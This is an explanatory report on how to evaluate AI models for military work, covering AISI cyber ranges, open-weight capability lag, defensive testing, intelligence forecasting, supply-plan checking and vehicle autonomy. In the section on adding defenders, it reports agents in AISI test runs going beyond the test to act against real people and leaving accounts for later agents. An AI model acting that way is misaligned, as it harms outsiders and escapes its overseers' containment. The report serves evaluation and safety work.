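In the paper that introduced the two ranges, Folkerts and colleagues report that the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. Most of AISI's later figures use 100 million tokens. The larger budget itself raises scores, so these figures should be treated as a separate series. In this later series, the best average rose from 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the strongest US models by July.

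Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version from later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, although ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. An evaluator therefore has to record exactly which version of a model it tested, because the model's name alone doesn't identify the version.

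AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from the hardest range so far, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI gave them no guidance on how to do it.

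Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Success rate did not distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and meant it to stay difficult for some time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

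A range without a planned route is more realistic, but it has no ready-made list of steps for measuring partial progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero therefore doesn't show how close it came to getting in. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

All the models that have solved Zero Energy are closed, so people can use them only through services their developers control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private network and remove its safeguards. Armed forces therefore have reason to know how good open-weight models are at cyber operations, because they might want to run one on a network with no outside connection and their opponents can do the same.

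AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer ranges, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

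The estimate rests on two open-weight models, and one of them fits it poorly. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier, so its lag on that range must have been longer than seven months. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has few ranges. It may also slightly underestimate the open-weight models because it made no special effort to find their best settings.

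Kimi K3 arrived in July, after AISI had made this estimate. Its results on The Last Ones fall between those of Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April, which implies a lag of roughly three to five months. CAISI described it as significantly below the most recent frontier models, because it averaged 17 steps and they averaged 28.5. Both descriptions are accurate, because the frontier moved so quickly in the spring of 2026 that a model a few months behind could be much less capable. AISI has not published a result for any open-weight model on Zero Energy, so the lag behind the Astra models is unknown.

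### From the range to a real operation

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it access. AISI was not sure that the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The Last Ones has an intentional path to the target, no defensive software and nobody monitoring the network. The model is also not penalised for actions that would set off alarms.

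The lack of a penalty for being noticed matters especially for military use, because an intelligence operation may need to stay hidden for months, and discovery can end it and warn the target. In The Last Ones, a run that would have alerted every defender on the network scores the same as one that nobody would have noticed. An evaluator could partly fix this by recording the alerts each run would have caused and reporting them alongside the number of steps.

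The agents on The Last Ones also used a standard collection of security-testing software and some additional tools. Professional defenders know the standard tools well, so an operation that relies on them might succeed in the range but fail quickly against a team that recognises them. Zero Energy provides some evidence on this point, because its computers ran automated protection and the Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the test.

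Even so, Zero Energy had no security team to investigate or respond. Zorz lists other differences from a real network. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that organisations accumulate. These differences don't all favour the attacker, because a smaller network is easier to navigate but offers fewer ways in.

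A mistake in the setup did favour the attacker by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately. Without that separation, the result is better evidence that the models can move through a protected network than that they can break into one.

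AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would require an uplift study.

Reports of real attacks help show which targets the simpler ranges resemble. In November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An undefended range may therefore be a fair model of many organisations that attackers reach in practice, though not of a military network monitored by a competent team.

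### Adding defenders

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of attack must include active defenders, and AISI said in the spring that it planned to add them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) shows how an evaluator can do this. The researchers first checked that their attacking agents could work through networks unopposed. They then ran attackers on the same networks with and without AI defenders. Since the networks stay the same, any difference in the attackers' success comes from the defence.

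The defenders ranged from agents that guarded a single chokepoint to agents on each machine, and they lowered the attackers' success rates by between 0 and 55 per cent. An attacker's score in a defended network therefore depends partly on the defender. To compare attackers fairly, an evaluator would have to test them all against the same defender or set of defenders. AI defenders make this practical because they can repeat the same exercise many times, whereas human teams tire and learn. But an attacker's results against AI defenders may not predict its results against people.

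More realism also makes a test harder to contain. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 range runs in July 2026 in which agents from several models had open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, but a member of the public had to catch the most serious attempt. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within the rules.

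AISI has since decided to restrict internet access, monitor runs in progress and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. For Zero Energy, it switched internet access off.

Poor containment can also distort the measurements. One of the agents in the July runs left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to a target. If a run succeeds because of something an earlier one left behind, the evaluator may count the same success twice. A sound harness restores the whole network to its original state before every run and prevents runs from communicating with each other.

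### How can evaluators test defence?

Military cyber units spend much of their effort protecting their own networks. This includes finding and repairing flaws, sorting through alerts and responding to intrusions. Evaluators can measure all of these tasks, but each needs its own scoring method.

The most realistic way to test whether models can find flaws is to use a system that people depend on. AISI did this in a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own cloud systems, with detection systems and defences that matched the live version. Every model it tried found problems worth fixing, and different models had different strengths. This is good evidence that the models are useful to defenders. But nobody knows how many flaws the systems contained, so the exercise cannot show what share the models found. An evaluator who plants a known number of flaws can calculate that share, but the test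 is less realistic.

Evaluators must check that the original attack fails against the repaired software and that the software still does its job. A model could block the attack by deleting the faulty feature, so evaluators also have to run the software's ordinary tests.

An accuracy score would be misleading for a model that screens security alerts, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. A model that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A more useful model might catch 9 of the 10 attacks and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the harmless alerts, which would send analysts about 100 false alarms a day along with the 9 real attacks. An evaluator should therefore report both how many attacks the model misses and how many harmless alerts it sends to analysts.

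Responding to an intrusion involves another trade-off, because disconnecting every computer stops the attack but also stops the organisation from working. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), and this trade-off is one reason why. A test that rewarded only defeating the attacker would favour AI defenders too disruptive for any real organisation to use.

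*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker called Lore works through a simulated network for a set period while a defending agent chooses responses. The researchers varied the attacker's strategy, the layout of the network and the traffic from simulated users. These variations help show whether the defender has learned to respond to attacks in general or only to a single network or opponent.

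Some of the defenders were specialised programs. Before they faced Lore in the range, they learned by trial and error in a simulator, from 2 million recorded moves. They ran on an ordinary computer, without the hardware that a large language model usually needs. The same test could be run with a language model, to show whether a general-purpose model does the job better than a small program trained for it.

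The researchers also gave the task to five people with experience of analysing computer logs. They could see the network only through a monitoring dashboard and respond only by choosing predefined actions on a web form. Three faced one version of Lore and two faced another. These groups are large enough to show whether people can do the task under these conditions, but too small to establish whether the agents do it better.

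## How can intelligence analysis, logistics and autonomy be tested?

Few tasks in intelligence analysis, logistics or autonomy can be scored by whether the model retrieves a file, so each field needs its own way to establish what is right. An analyst's judgement is right if it matches facts the analyst could not see, so the evaluator must either invent those facts or wait for events to reveal them. A supply plan consists of quantities, times and routes, which a program can check against the limits of trucks and roads. When a model steers a vehicle, each decision changes the situation it faces next, so the evaluator needs a simulator or a test ground that responds to those decisions.

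### Intelligence reports with a planted answer

An evaluator can plant an answer by deciding what is true in an imaginary situation and then writing documents that reveal it imperfectly. Suppose the team with the river crossing wants to test whether a model can tell if enemy engineers have reached the far bank. The team decides that they have, and writes thirty reports. A satellite image from this morning shows bridging vehicles under nets near the water. An intercepted radio message places the engineers at their depot, but it is four days old. A deserter who hopes for asylum says the far bank is empty. Three newspapers, all repeating the same government statement, report that the engineers have gone to another front. The other reports are about unrelated subjects.

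A model that guesses between yes and no will be right half the time, so the team also scores the reasons it gives. The model gets credit for stating that the intercept is out of date and that the deserter may be saying what his questioners want to hear. It also has to treat the three newspapers as one source.

The team can learn more by changing a detail and running the model again. If the dates are changed so that the image is four days old and the intercept is from this morning, the evidence supports the opposite conclusion, and a model that gives the same answer to both versions has ignored the dates. Another version could leave out both the image and the intercept. A correct response would then state that the documents do not settle the matter and suggest what to collect next. Without versions like this, a model that always gives a definite answer would look better than it is.

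The planted answer gives the evaluator a definite answer to score against, but it makes the test less realistic. Someone wrote the clues to be found, while in real reporting the decisive fact may be missing without anyone knowing it. The team should at least have a few analysts work through the packet first. If they don't reach the planted answer, the packet is probably flawed.

Public tests cover parts of this work. Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026), some of them from the US Army's research laboratory, wrote questions that a model can answer only by combining maps, orders and intelligence reports from a simulated operation. The models they tested struggled. In cyber intelligence, *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) follows an analyst's workflow from triage through deeper search to the draft report. Chen and colleagues object that analysts rarely receive multiple-choice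 questions, and that many existing tests reward overlap in wording more than useful detail. Scoring each stage separately also helps to locate a failure, because a model that discards the satellite image during triage will write a poor report however well it drafts.

Weighing sources that contradict each other is one of an intelligence service's main tasks, but there is little public evidence on how well models do it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, by the RAND researchers Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), lists agreement and conflict between documents as something a later version of its benchmark could cover.

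### Tradecraft standards as a rubric

US intelligence agencies already have written criteria for a good report. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes nine tradecraft standards that every US intelligence agency must use to review its own reports. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007 and the director approved revisions in 2015 and June 2023, so an evaluator should record which edition a rubric follows.

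The standards are too general to use directly for grading, because two graders could easily disagree about whether a report "properly describes" its sources. An evaluator who wrote the documents can replace the general standard with a check for a specific fact, as in these items for the river crossing.

| Tradecraft standard | Item in the rubric |
|---|---|
| Describes the quality of sources | States that the deserter hopes for asylum |
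| Explains uncertainty | Gives a likelihood that the engineers are on the far bank and names information that would change it |
| Separates information from judgement | Treats the vehicles under nets as observed and their purpose as inferred |
| Analyses alternatives | Considers whether the vehicles are decoys |
| Explains change | Notes that last week's summary placed the engineers at their depot |
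| Makes accurate judgements | Concludes that the engineers are probably on the far bank |

A program can check a few of the rules with little human help. ODNI prescribes seven degrees of likelihood, each with a range of probabilities, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". It also forbids analysts from stating a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence describes the basis for a judgement rather than the likelihood of the event. A simple search can flag a sentence that contains both "high confidence" and "very likely". Checking the other rules requires an expert or a model judge, which raises the same problems of agreement as in planning.

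An outside evaluator may not be able to reproduce an official grade. ODNI gives the agencies its own rating criteria for applying the standards, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) reported that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public. A score from a university rubric is therefore based on the directive and may differ from a government reviewer's.

A more fundamental limit is that only one of the nine standards concerns whether the judgements are accurate. The others mostly concern how an analyst reasons and writes, and language models are good at producing text in a required form. A report could describe every source, list two alternatives, choose its likelihood terms correctly and still get the engineers' position wrong. A model could also avoid error by never committing to a judgement. Under the directive, human analysts should not avoid difficult judgements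 to reduce the risk of being wrong. A rubric should likewise give no credit for a report that leaves the commander's question open when the documents answer it.

### Forecasts that events can score

An evaluator can avoid writing an answer key by asking the model for the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, then scoring the forecast once that date has passed. The answer also can't be in any model's training data, which is harder to guarantee for questions about past events.

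The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, the evaluator takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose a model makes three forecasts about the coming month.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
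|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy closes the border crossing | 0.8 | Happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The two sides sign a ceasefire | 0.3 | Did not happen | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| The enemy attacks the port | 0.9 | Did not happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The average is 0.94 ÷ 3, or 0.31. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The model's forecasts were on the right side of 0.5 for two of the three questions, but the confident error about the port accounts for 86 per cent of the total. If its forecast for the port had been 0.6, the average would have been 0.16.

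Squaring the errors also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when f equals p. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as one who says 0.5.

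Rare events make a forecasting model look better than it is, as they do with a model that screens security alerts. If attacks occur at one in fifty monitored borders each month, a constant forecast of 2 per cent for every border has an expected Brier score of about 0.02. The evaluator should publish the constant forecast's score alongside the model's, so that readers can see what the model adds.

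The likelihood terms in the tradecraft standards are too coarse for this kind of scoring. If an analyst calls an event "likely" and it happens, the squared error could be from 0.04 to 0.20, depending on which probability within the term's range the analyst meant. An evaluator who wants to grade a report both ways should ask for a numerical probability as well as a likelihood term.

### Have models caught up with human forecasters?

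Forecasting has better human comparisons than any other part of intelligence work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests models and people on questions about future events and updates a public ranking as the outcomes become known. Half of the overall score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from questions generated automatically from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

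Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a Brier score of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one the institute ran a year later. Superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017, and the institute estimated that models would catch up around November 2026. They probably caught up sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

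The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, which weakens that comparison because they and the latest models have no questions in common. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, gives people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

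Although the two teams tied, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and people took six of the top ten individual places. The tie is therefore not a good reason for an agency to expect a single forecasting system to match its best analysts. Adding more systems to a team does not always help either. A team of all 274 AI entrants did much worse than the team of ten AI systems, losing to the professionals by 12 points per question.

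A good score may also reflect less independent analysis than it seems to. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that when GPT-4.5 saw the market price for a question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in the matter, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. GPT-4.5 is an old model, and newer ones may rely less on the market. But an intelligence agency will often ask questions that no market covers, and an evaluator who wants to know how a model would do on those should withhold the prices.

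Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards short time horizons. This is hard to avoid, since an evaluation that reports every six months cannot score a five-year estimate. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the things still to test. These are very important to a headquarters, which needs to know how the enemy will respond if its own forces cross a river or stay put. The forces will do only one of these, so an evaluator can score only one of the two forecasts.

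Some judgements can never be scored. The public may not learn for decades what a government intended, and a warning can prevent the attack it predicts and so give an accurate analyst a bad score. Planted answers work better for questions about intentions or hidden facts, while forecasts are better for events that outsiders can confirm.

### Checking a supply plan by program

A program that checks a supply plan first tests whether the plan is feasible, meaning that it stays within all limits on things like capacity, time and fuel. The program assesses how good the plan is only if it passes this test.

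Suppose the team at the river crossing asks a model to deliver 110 tonnes of fuel to the infantry. The model sends six trucks by the shortest road.

| Requirement | Limit | Model's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel delivered | At least 110 tonnes | 120 tonnes | Pass |
| Load per truck | At most 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | Pass |
| Journey time | At most 6 hours | 4.5 hours | Pass |
| Fuel each truck burns | At most 400 litres | 180 litres | Pass |
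| Weight of a loaded truck on the bridge | At most 40 tonnes | 44 tonnes | Fail |

The plan costs $56,000. A solver, which is a program that searches for the best plan within the limits, has found one for $50,000. The difference as a share of the solver's cost is the optimality gap:

(cost of the plan − cost of the best known plan) ÷ cost of the best known plan

Here it is 6,000 ÷ 50,000, or 12 per cent. A commander short of time might accept a plan that costs that much more than necessary, but this one must score zero because it sends 44-tonne trucks over a bridge that can bear only 40 tonnes, so the fuel may never arrive. An evaluator who gave partial credit would report, accurately, that the plan met four of five requirements at a modest extra cost, even though the infantry could not rely on it for fuel.

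Another reason to check feasibility first is that breaking a limit often makes a plan cheaper, because the trucks avoid a detour or carry more than they should. If the evaluator calculated the gap for infeasible plans too, a model that ignored the bridge could appear to beat the solver.

The evaluator has to decide in advance which limits are absolute. Engineers sometimes let an overweight vehicle cross a bridge slowly and alone, and a delivery ten minutes late is usually only a nuisance. The documents should state any such exception, and the program should allow it. Lateness can count against a plan without ruling it out.

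*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) uses this order of checks on 200 tasks from ten fields, including vehicle routing and crew assignment. Its program tests every constraint, records each violation and calculates the cost from the plan itself, because a model may add it up wrongly. The program then compares the result with an optimum proved by a commercial solver.

For larger problems, the best possible plan may be unknown. The evaluator can compare a model's plan with the best known plan, which the model might beat, and with a lower bound, a value that no plan can go below. For example, if one truck's route takes at least five hours, no plan that includes that route can finish sooner. A plan close to the lower bound is certainly good.

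The reference results used for scoring also need checking. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) examined standard scheduling problems that researchers have studied for years. It showed that four published results were impossible to achieve on the problem files as distributed, and found two published schedules that assigned work to machines unable to do it. A model measured against such references would seem worse than it was. Albrecht and colleagues also ran their own checking programs on deliberately corrupted schedules, and the programs rejected all of them. Any evaluator has the resources to run the same test.

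### Can general models do the calculations?

Some companies that sell military AI argue that general-purpose models are unsuited to this work. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Andrew Markoff, a former Marine and co-founder of Smack Technologies, describes an operation in which sensors, escorts and strike aircraft must come together from around the world, with each task timed to the second. He says models such as Claude can't do the detailed time and space calculations this requires, or trade one goal against another. His company had just raised $32 million to build an alternative.

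Some users agree with him. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* quotes Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander, as saying that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are poor at developing courses of action. Bell has no product to sell, so his view is more persuasive than a vendor's, but it reflects only one unit's experience.

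The claim has some support when the model has to plan unaided. Tso and colleagues gave their models no solver or way to run code, and accepted one answer per task. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, produced a feasible plan for 65 per cent of the tasks. On vehicle routing, Claude Opus 4.6 produced feasible plans for 10 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.2 for 80 per cent, but no model found an optimal route. Almost every crew assignment broke at least one rule. Feasible plans were usually good, averaging 89 to 96 per cent of the optimal value, depending on the model. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

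Human planners would use software for such problems, and a general model can write its own. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on practical work. It contains 31 tasks from projects for which companies had paid experts a total of $3.68 million. Eleven models received the original files, with identifying details removed, and could write and run code. In one group of tasks, the model writes a program to manage a bicycle-hire network. Every hour for eight hours, the program has to decide how many bicycles to move between stations, planning four hours ahead without knowing the demand. An army that resupplies scattered units has a similar problem, but an enemy may also be trying to destroy its supplies.

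The model has to ask a simulated client for some facts that the files leave out. The client answers questions about the business, but gives at most three new facts per question and no technical advice. A hidden program then checks the plan on every test case, and a single violation gives the whole task a score of zero. A feasible plan scores 1 if it is as good as the expert's solution that the original client accepted, and more if it is better.

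Grok 4.6 came first in the main comparison, producing feasible plans 88 per cent of the time and scoring 0.87 overall, against 1 for the experts. About 86 per cent of its shortfall came from infeasible plans, since its feasible ones were nearly as good as the experts'. The other models followed the same pattern, and several slightly outdid the experts when their plans were feasible. Switching from the main harness to another raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0.85 to 0.94 but lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's from 0.63 to 0.34. Some of the researchers work for Tencent, which makes two of the tested models, but those models finished eighth and last.

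Wang and colleagues traced 69 per cent of Grok 4.6's mistakes to the goal it had set itself or its handling of uncertainty. It had often written a working program for the wrong problem. The models also asked at least 87 per cent of their questions before writing any code to solve the task, and seldom went back to the client when a result looked odd.

The evidence against the vendors is stronger still on pure calculation. Albrecht and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a famous unsolved scheduling problem with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. Each job must pass through every machine in a set order, and the aim is to finish all 100,000 operations as early as possible. The previous best schedule, from a specialised commercial solver, took 533,080 units of time. The model worked alone for 102 minutes with free software, at a cost of about $10, and found a schedule that took 527,000. No schedule can take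 less than 522,298, because the longest job needs that much time by itself.

The model succeeded by reformulating the problem. It spent the first 42 minutes trying to shorten a complete schedule, with little progress. It then fixed a finishing time in advance, which gave every operation a narrow window in which to start, and searched for a schedule without clashes. Each time it found one, it set an earlier finishing time.

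This was the best of sixteen attempts, but five of the six by Claude Opus 5 beat the commercial record. None by the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did. Albrecht and colleagues later ran the model's program and two commercial solvers on the same computer for 30 minutes each. The program reached 525,515, while the solvers reached 539,566 and 543,034. The comparison somewhat favoured the program, because the model had tailored it to one kind of problem, while the solvers have to handle many. On some problems with transport robots, a commercial solver did better than the model's program.

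Markoff's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about calculation. His example of tasks that must follow each other at exact intervals is a scheduling problem, and a general model has beaten specialised software at one with 100,000 operations. The claim could still hold for plans that depend on terrain, aircraft performance or moving targets, which none of these studies includes. All the durations in the 100,000-operation problem are also known and fixed. A model might schedule a strike perfectly but rely on a wrong figure for how far a fully loaded helicopter can fly. An evaluator could settle this by giving the vendor's model and a general model the same packet and the same ability to run code, then checking both plans with the same program.

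Smack Technologies and similar companies also argue, more convincingly, that troops need AI that works without a connection to a distant data centre. The program that the model wrote in the scheduling study partly meets this need, because it runs on an ordinary workstation without the model. A headquarters could have such a tool written and checked before losing its connection, but the tool would help only if later problems were of the same kind.

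### Testing models that direct vehicles and robots

Autonomy here means that a model directs a drone, ground vehicle or robot. The model may steer directly, or it may choose where to go and leave the steering to conventional software. Evaluators should state which arrangement they tested, because the second is much easier for a language model, and in that case the conventional software may have caused a crash.

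Most testing has to start in a simulator. At each step the harness gives the model what the vehicle's sensors would show, the model issues a command, and the simulator calculates the result. The harness records whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it hit anything, left its permitted area or ignored an order to stop. These outcomes need separate counts because a single score could hide, for example, that a drone finds its target in 95 per cent of runs but strays over a village in 3 per cent.

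The simulation must keep running while the model reaches a decision, because pausing it would hide the effects of the delay. The compressed models tested in WARBENCH took 17 to 20 seconds per decision, and in that time a vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 170 to 200 metres.

The evaluator has to choose scenarios that cover the conditions of use. A ground vehicle's performance, for example, may depend on light, weather, terrain, traffic and the quality of its radio link. If the evaluator distinguishes four levels of each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. The evaluator can run all of them many times in a simulator, but not in a field trial. Sixteen carefully chosen scenarios can include every pair of levels at least once, such as fog with a weak radio link. They will still miss most combinations of three conditions, and some failures occur only when three particular conditions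 are present together.

Evaluators can also use a program to search for scenarios in which the vehicle fails. This finds faults much faster than random sampling, but the results don't give a failure rate, since the search selects the worst cases. To estimate a rate, the evaluator needs scenarios that occur about as often in the test as they would in use.

### What a run without failures proves

A vehicle that completes 30 runs without an accident probably still has a true accident rate above zero, and the evaluator can calculate how high it might be. If the chance of an accident in one run is p, the chance of none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with an accident-free record is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, is very close to 3/n, or about 10 per cent for 30 runs.

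After 30 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 accident-free runs, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. The same calculation applies to any test with a perfect record. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, but its true failure rate could still be more than 20 per cent.

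A single accident raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developers then fix the fault, they can't remove that run from the record and keep the rest, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand runs on the same dry road show only that the vehicle is safe on that road. If the runs were simulated, the limit applies only to the simulated vehicle, because the results exclude accidents caused by conditions the simulator does not model, such as mud.

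### From the simulator to the field

Engineers usually close this gap by making the tests more realistic in stages. They first connect the vehicle's own computer to the simulator, which shows whether the model runs fast enough on the real hardware. They then test the vehicle on a closed range with a person ready to take over, and only afterwards in an exercise with troops.

Field runs are too few to establish a low failure rate by themselves, but they can show whether the simulator is accurate. The evaluator repeats some simulated scenarios, both easy and hard, on the range and compares the results. If the simulator predicted success in 19 runs out of 20 and the vehicle succeeds in only 12, the thousands of simulated runs are weak evidence of how the real vehicle will perform. Every time the safety driver takes over should count as a failure of the model, even if no harm would have followed.

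One defence programme has moved from simulator to field tests largely in public, though it used specialised neural networks rather than language models. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The simulator gave the program exact information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor could have provided. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with AI agents flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. The agents eventually flew against a crewed F-16 at close range, but DARPA did not publish who won.

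Even if all 21 flights had passed without a safety failure, the 3/n rule would allow a failure rate of up to 14 per cent per flight. Even that limit would be too optimistic, because the rule assumes repeated trials of one system, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. The flights did demonstrate that AI could fly such an aircraft in close combat, and they were a good way to find faults.

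There is little public evidence about general-purpose models controlling military vehicles. Armed forces and manufacturers own most test ranges and field data, and outside teams can seldom repeat a field trial. The scheduling study includes a loosely related civilian task, in which two robots carry work between machines in a factory. With some guidance from the researchers, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that improved on the best valid published schedules for seven of ten standard problems. This shows that a model can help dispatch vehicles, but not that it can drive them, because the travel times in these problems are fixed and the robots never break down or meet an obstacle.

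## What must be fixed so that another team gets the same result?

Another team can check an evaluation by recalculating the scores from the published verdicts, by grading the same answers again, or by running the models again from the start. Recalculation should give exactly the same numbers. Regrading usually gives slightly different numbers when the grader is a model. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran MA-Bench's judge a second time on the items that planners had also graded, the judge's kappa changed by 0.004. Running the models again produces new answers, so the scores will differ somewhat by chance. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the teams can find out what else changed only if the first team recorded how it ran the test.

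### What to record about each part of the harness

A model's name is not enough to identify it, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed. For an open-weight model, the record should also name the company that ran it, because companies may run the same model differently. One may compress it to save memory, and another may limit how much text it can read at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed in July 2026, warns that these versions can differ materially in capability. Without the company's name, a second team that gets lower scores can't tell whether it made a mistake or tested a less capable version.

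Temperature and reasoning effort must also be fixed. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, though some variation remains even at zero because of the way providers process requests in batches. Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In MA-Bench, ten of the twenty models ran at medium effort and ten at their provider's default. The paper labels the same set of GPT-5.6 Sol briefs "default" in one table and "medium" in another. The two settings may well be identical, but a provider can change its default, and a team with only the paper would then have to guess which setting to use. The choice can affect a ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.338 at low effort and 0.417 at high effort, a bigger difference than the gap between most neighbouring models.

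The record needs the full text of the prompt, including any standing instructions and the order of the documents. Researchers at Princeton tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents often coped with real faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when the same request was reworded. A second team that writes its own prompt from a description of the original may therefore be running a different test.

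For an agent, the evaluator must also list the tools and their versions. Suppose a model produces good supply plans because it can run code, but the published method doesn't mention this. A second team that gives the model only text will get much worse plans and may conclude that the model has declined. The evaluator must also specify the agent loop, which determines how much of its earlier work the model can see, what happens after an error and when the run ends. In the tests on paid optimisation projects, a change of harness improved one model's score and almost halved another's.

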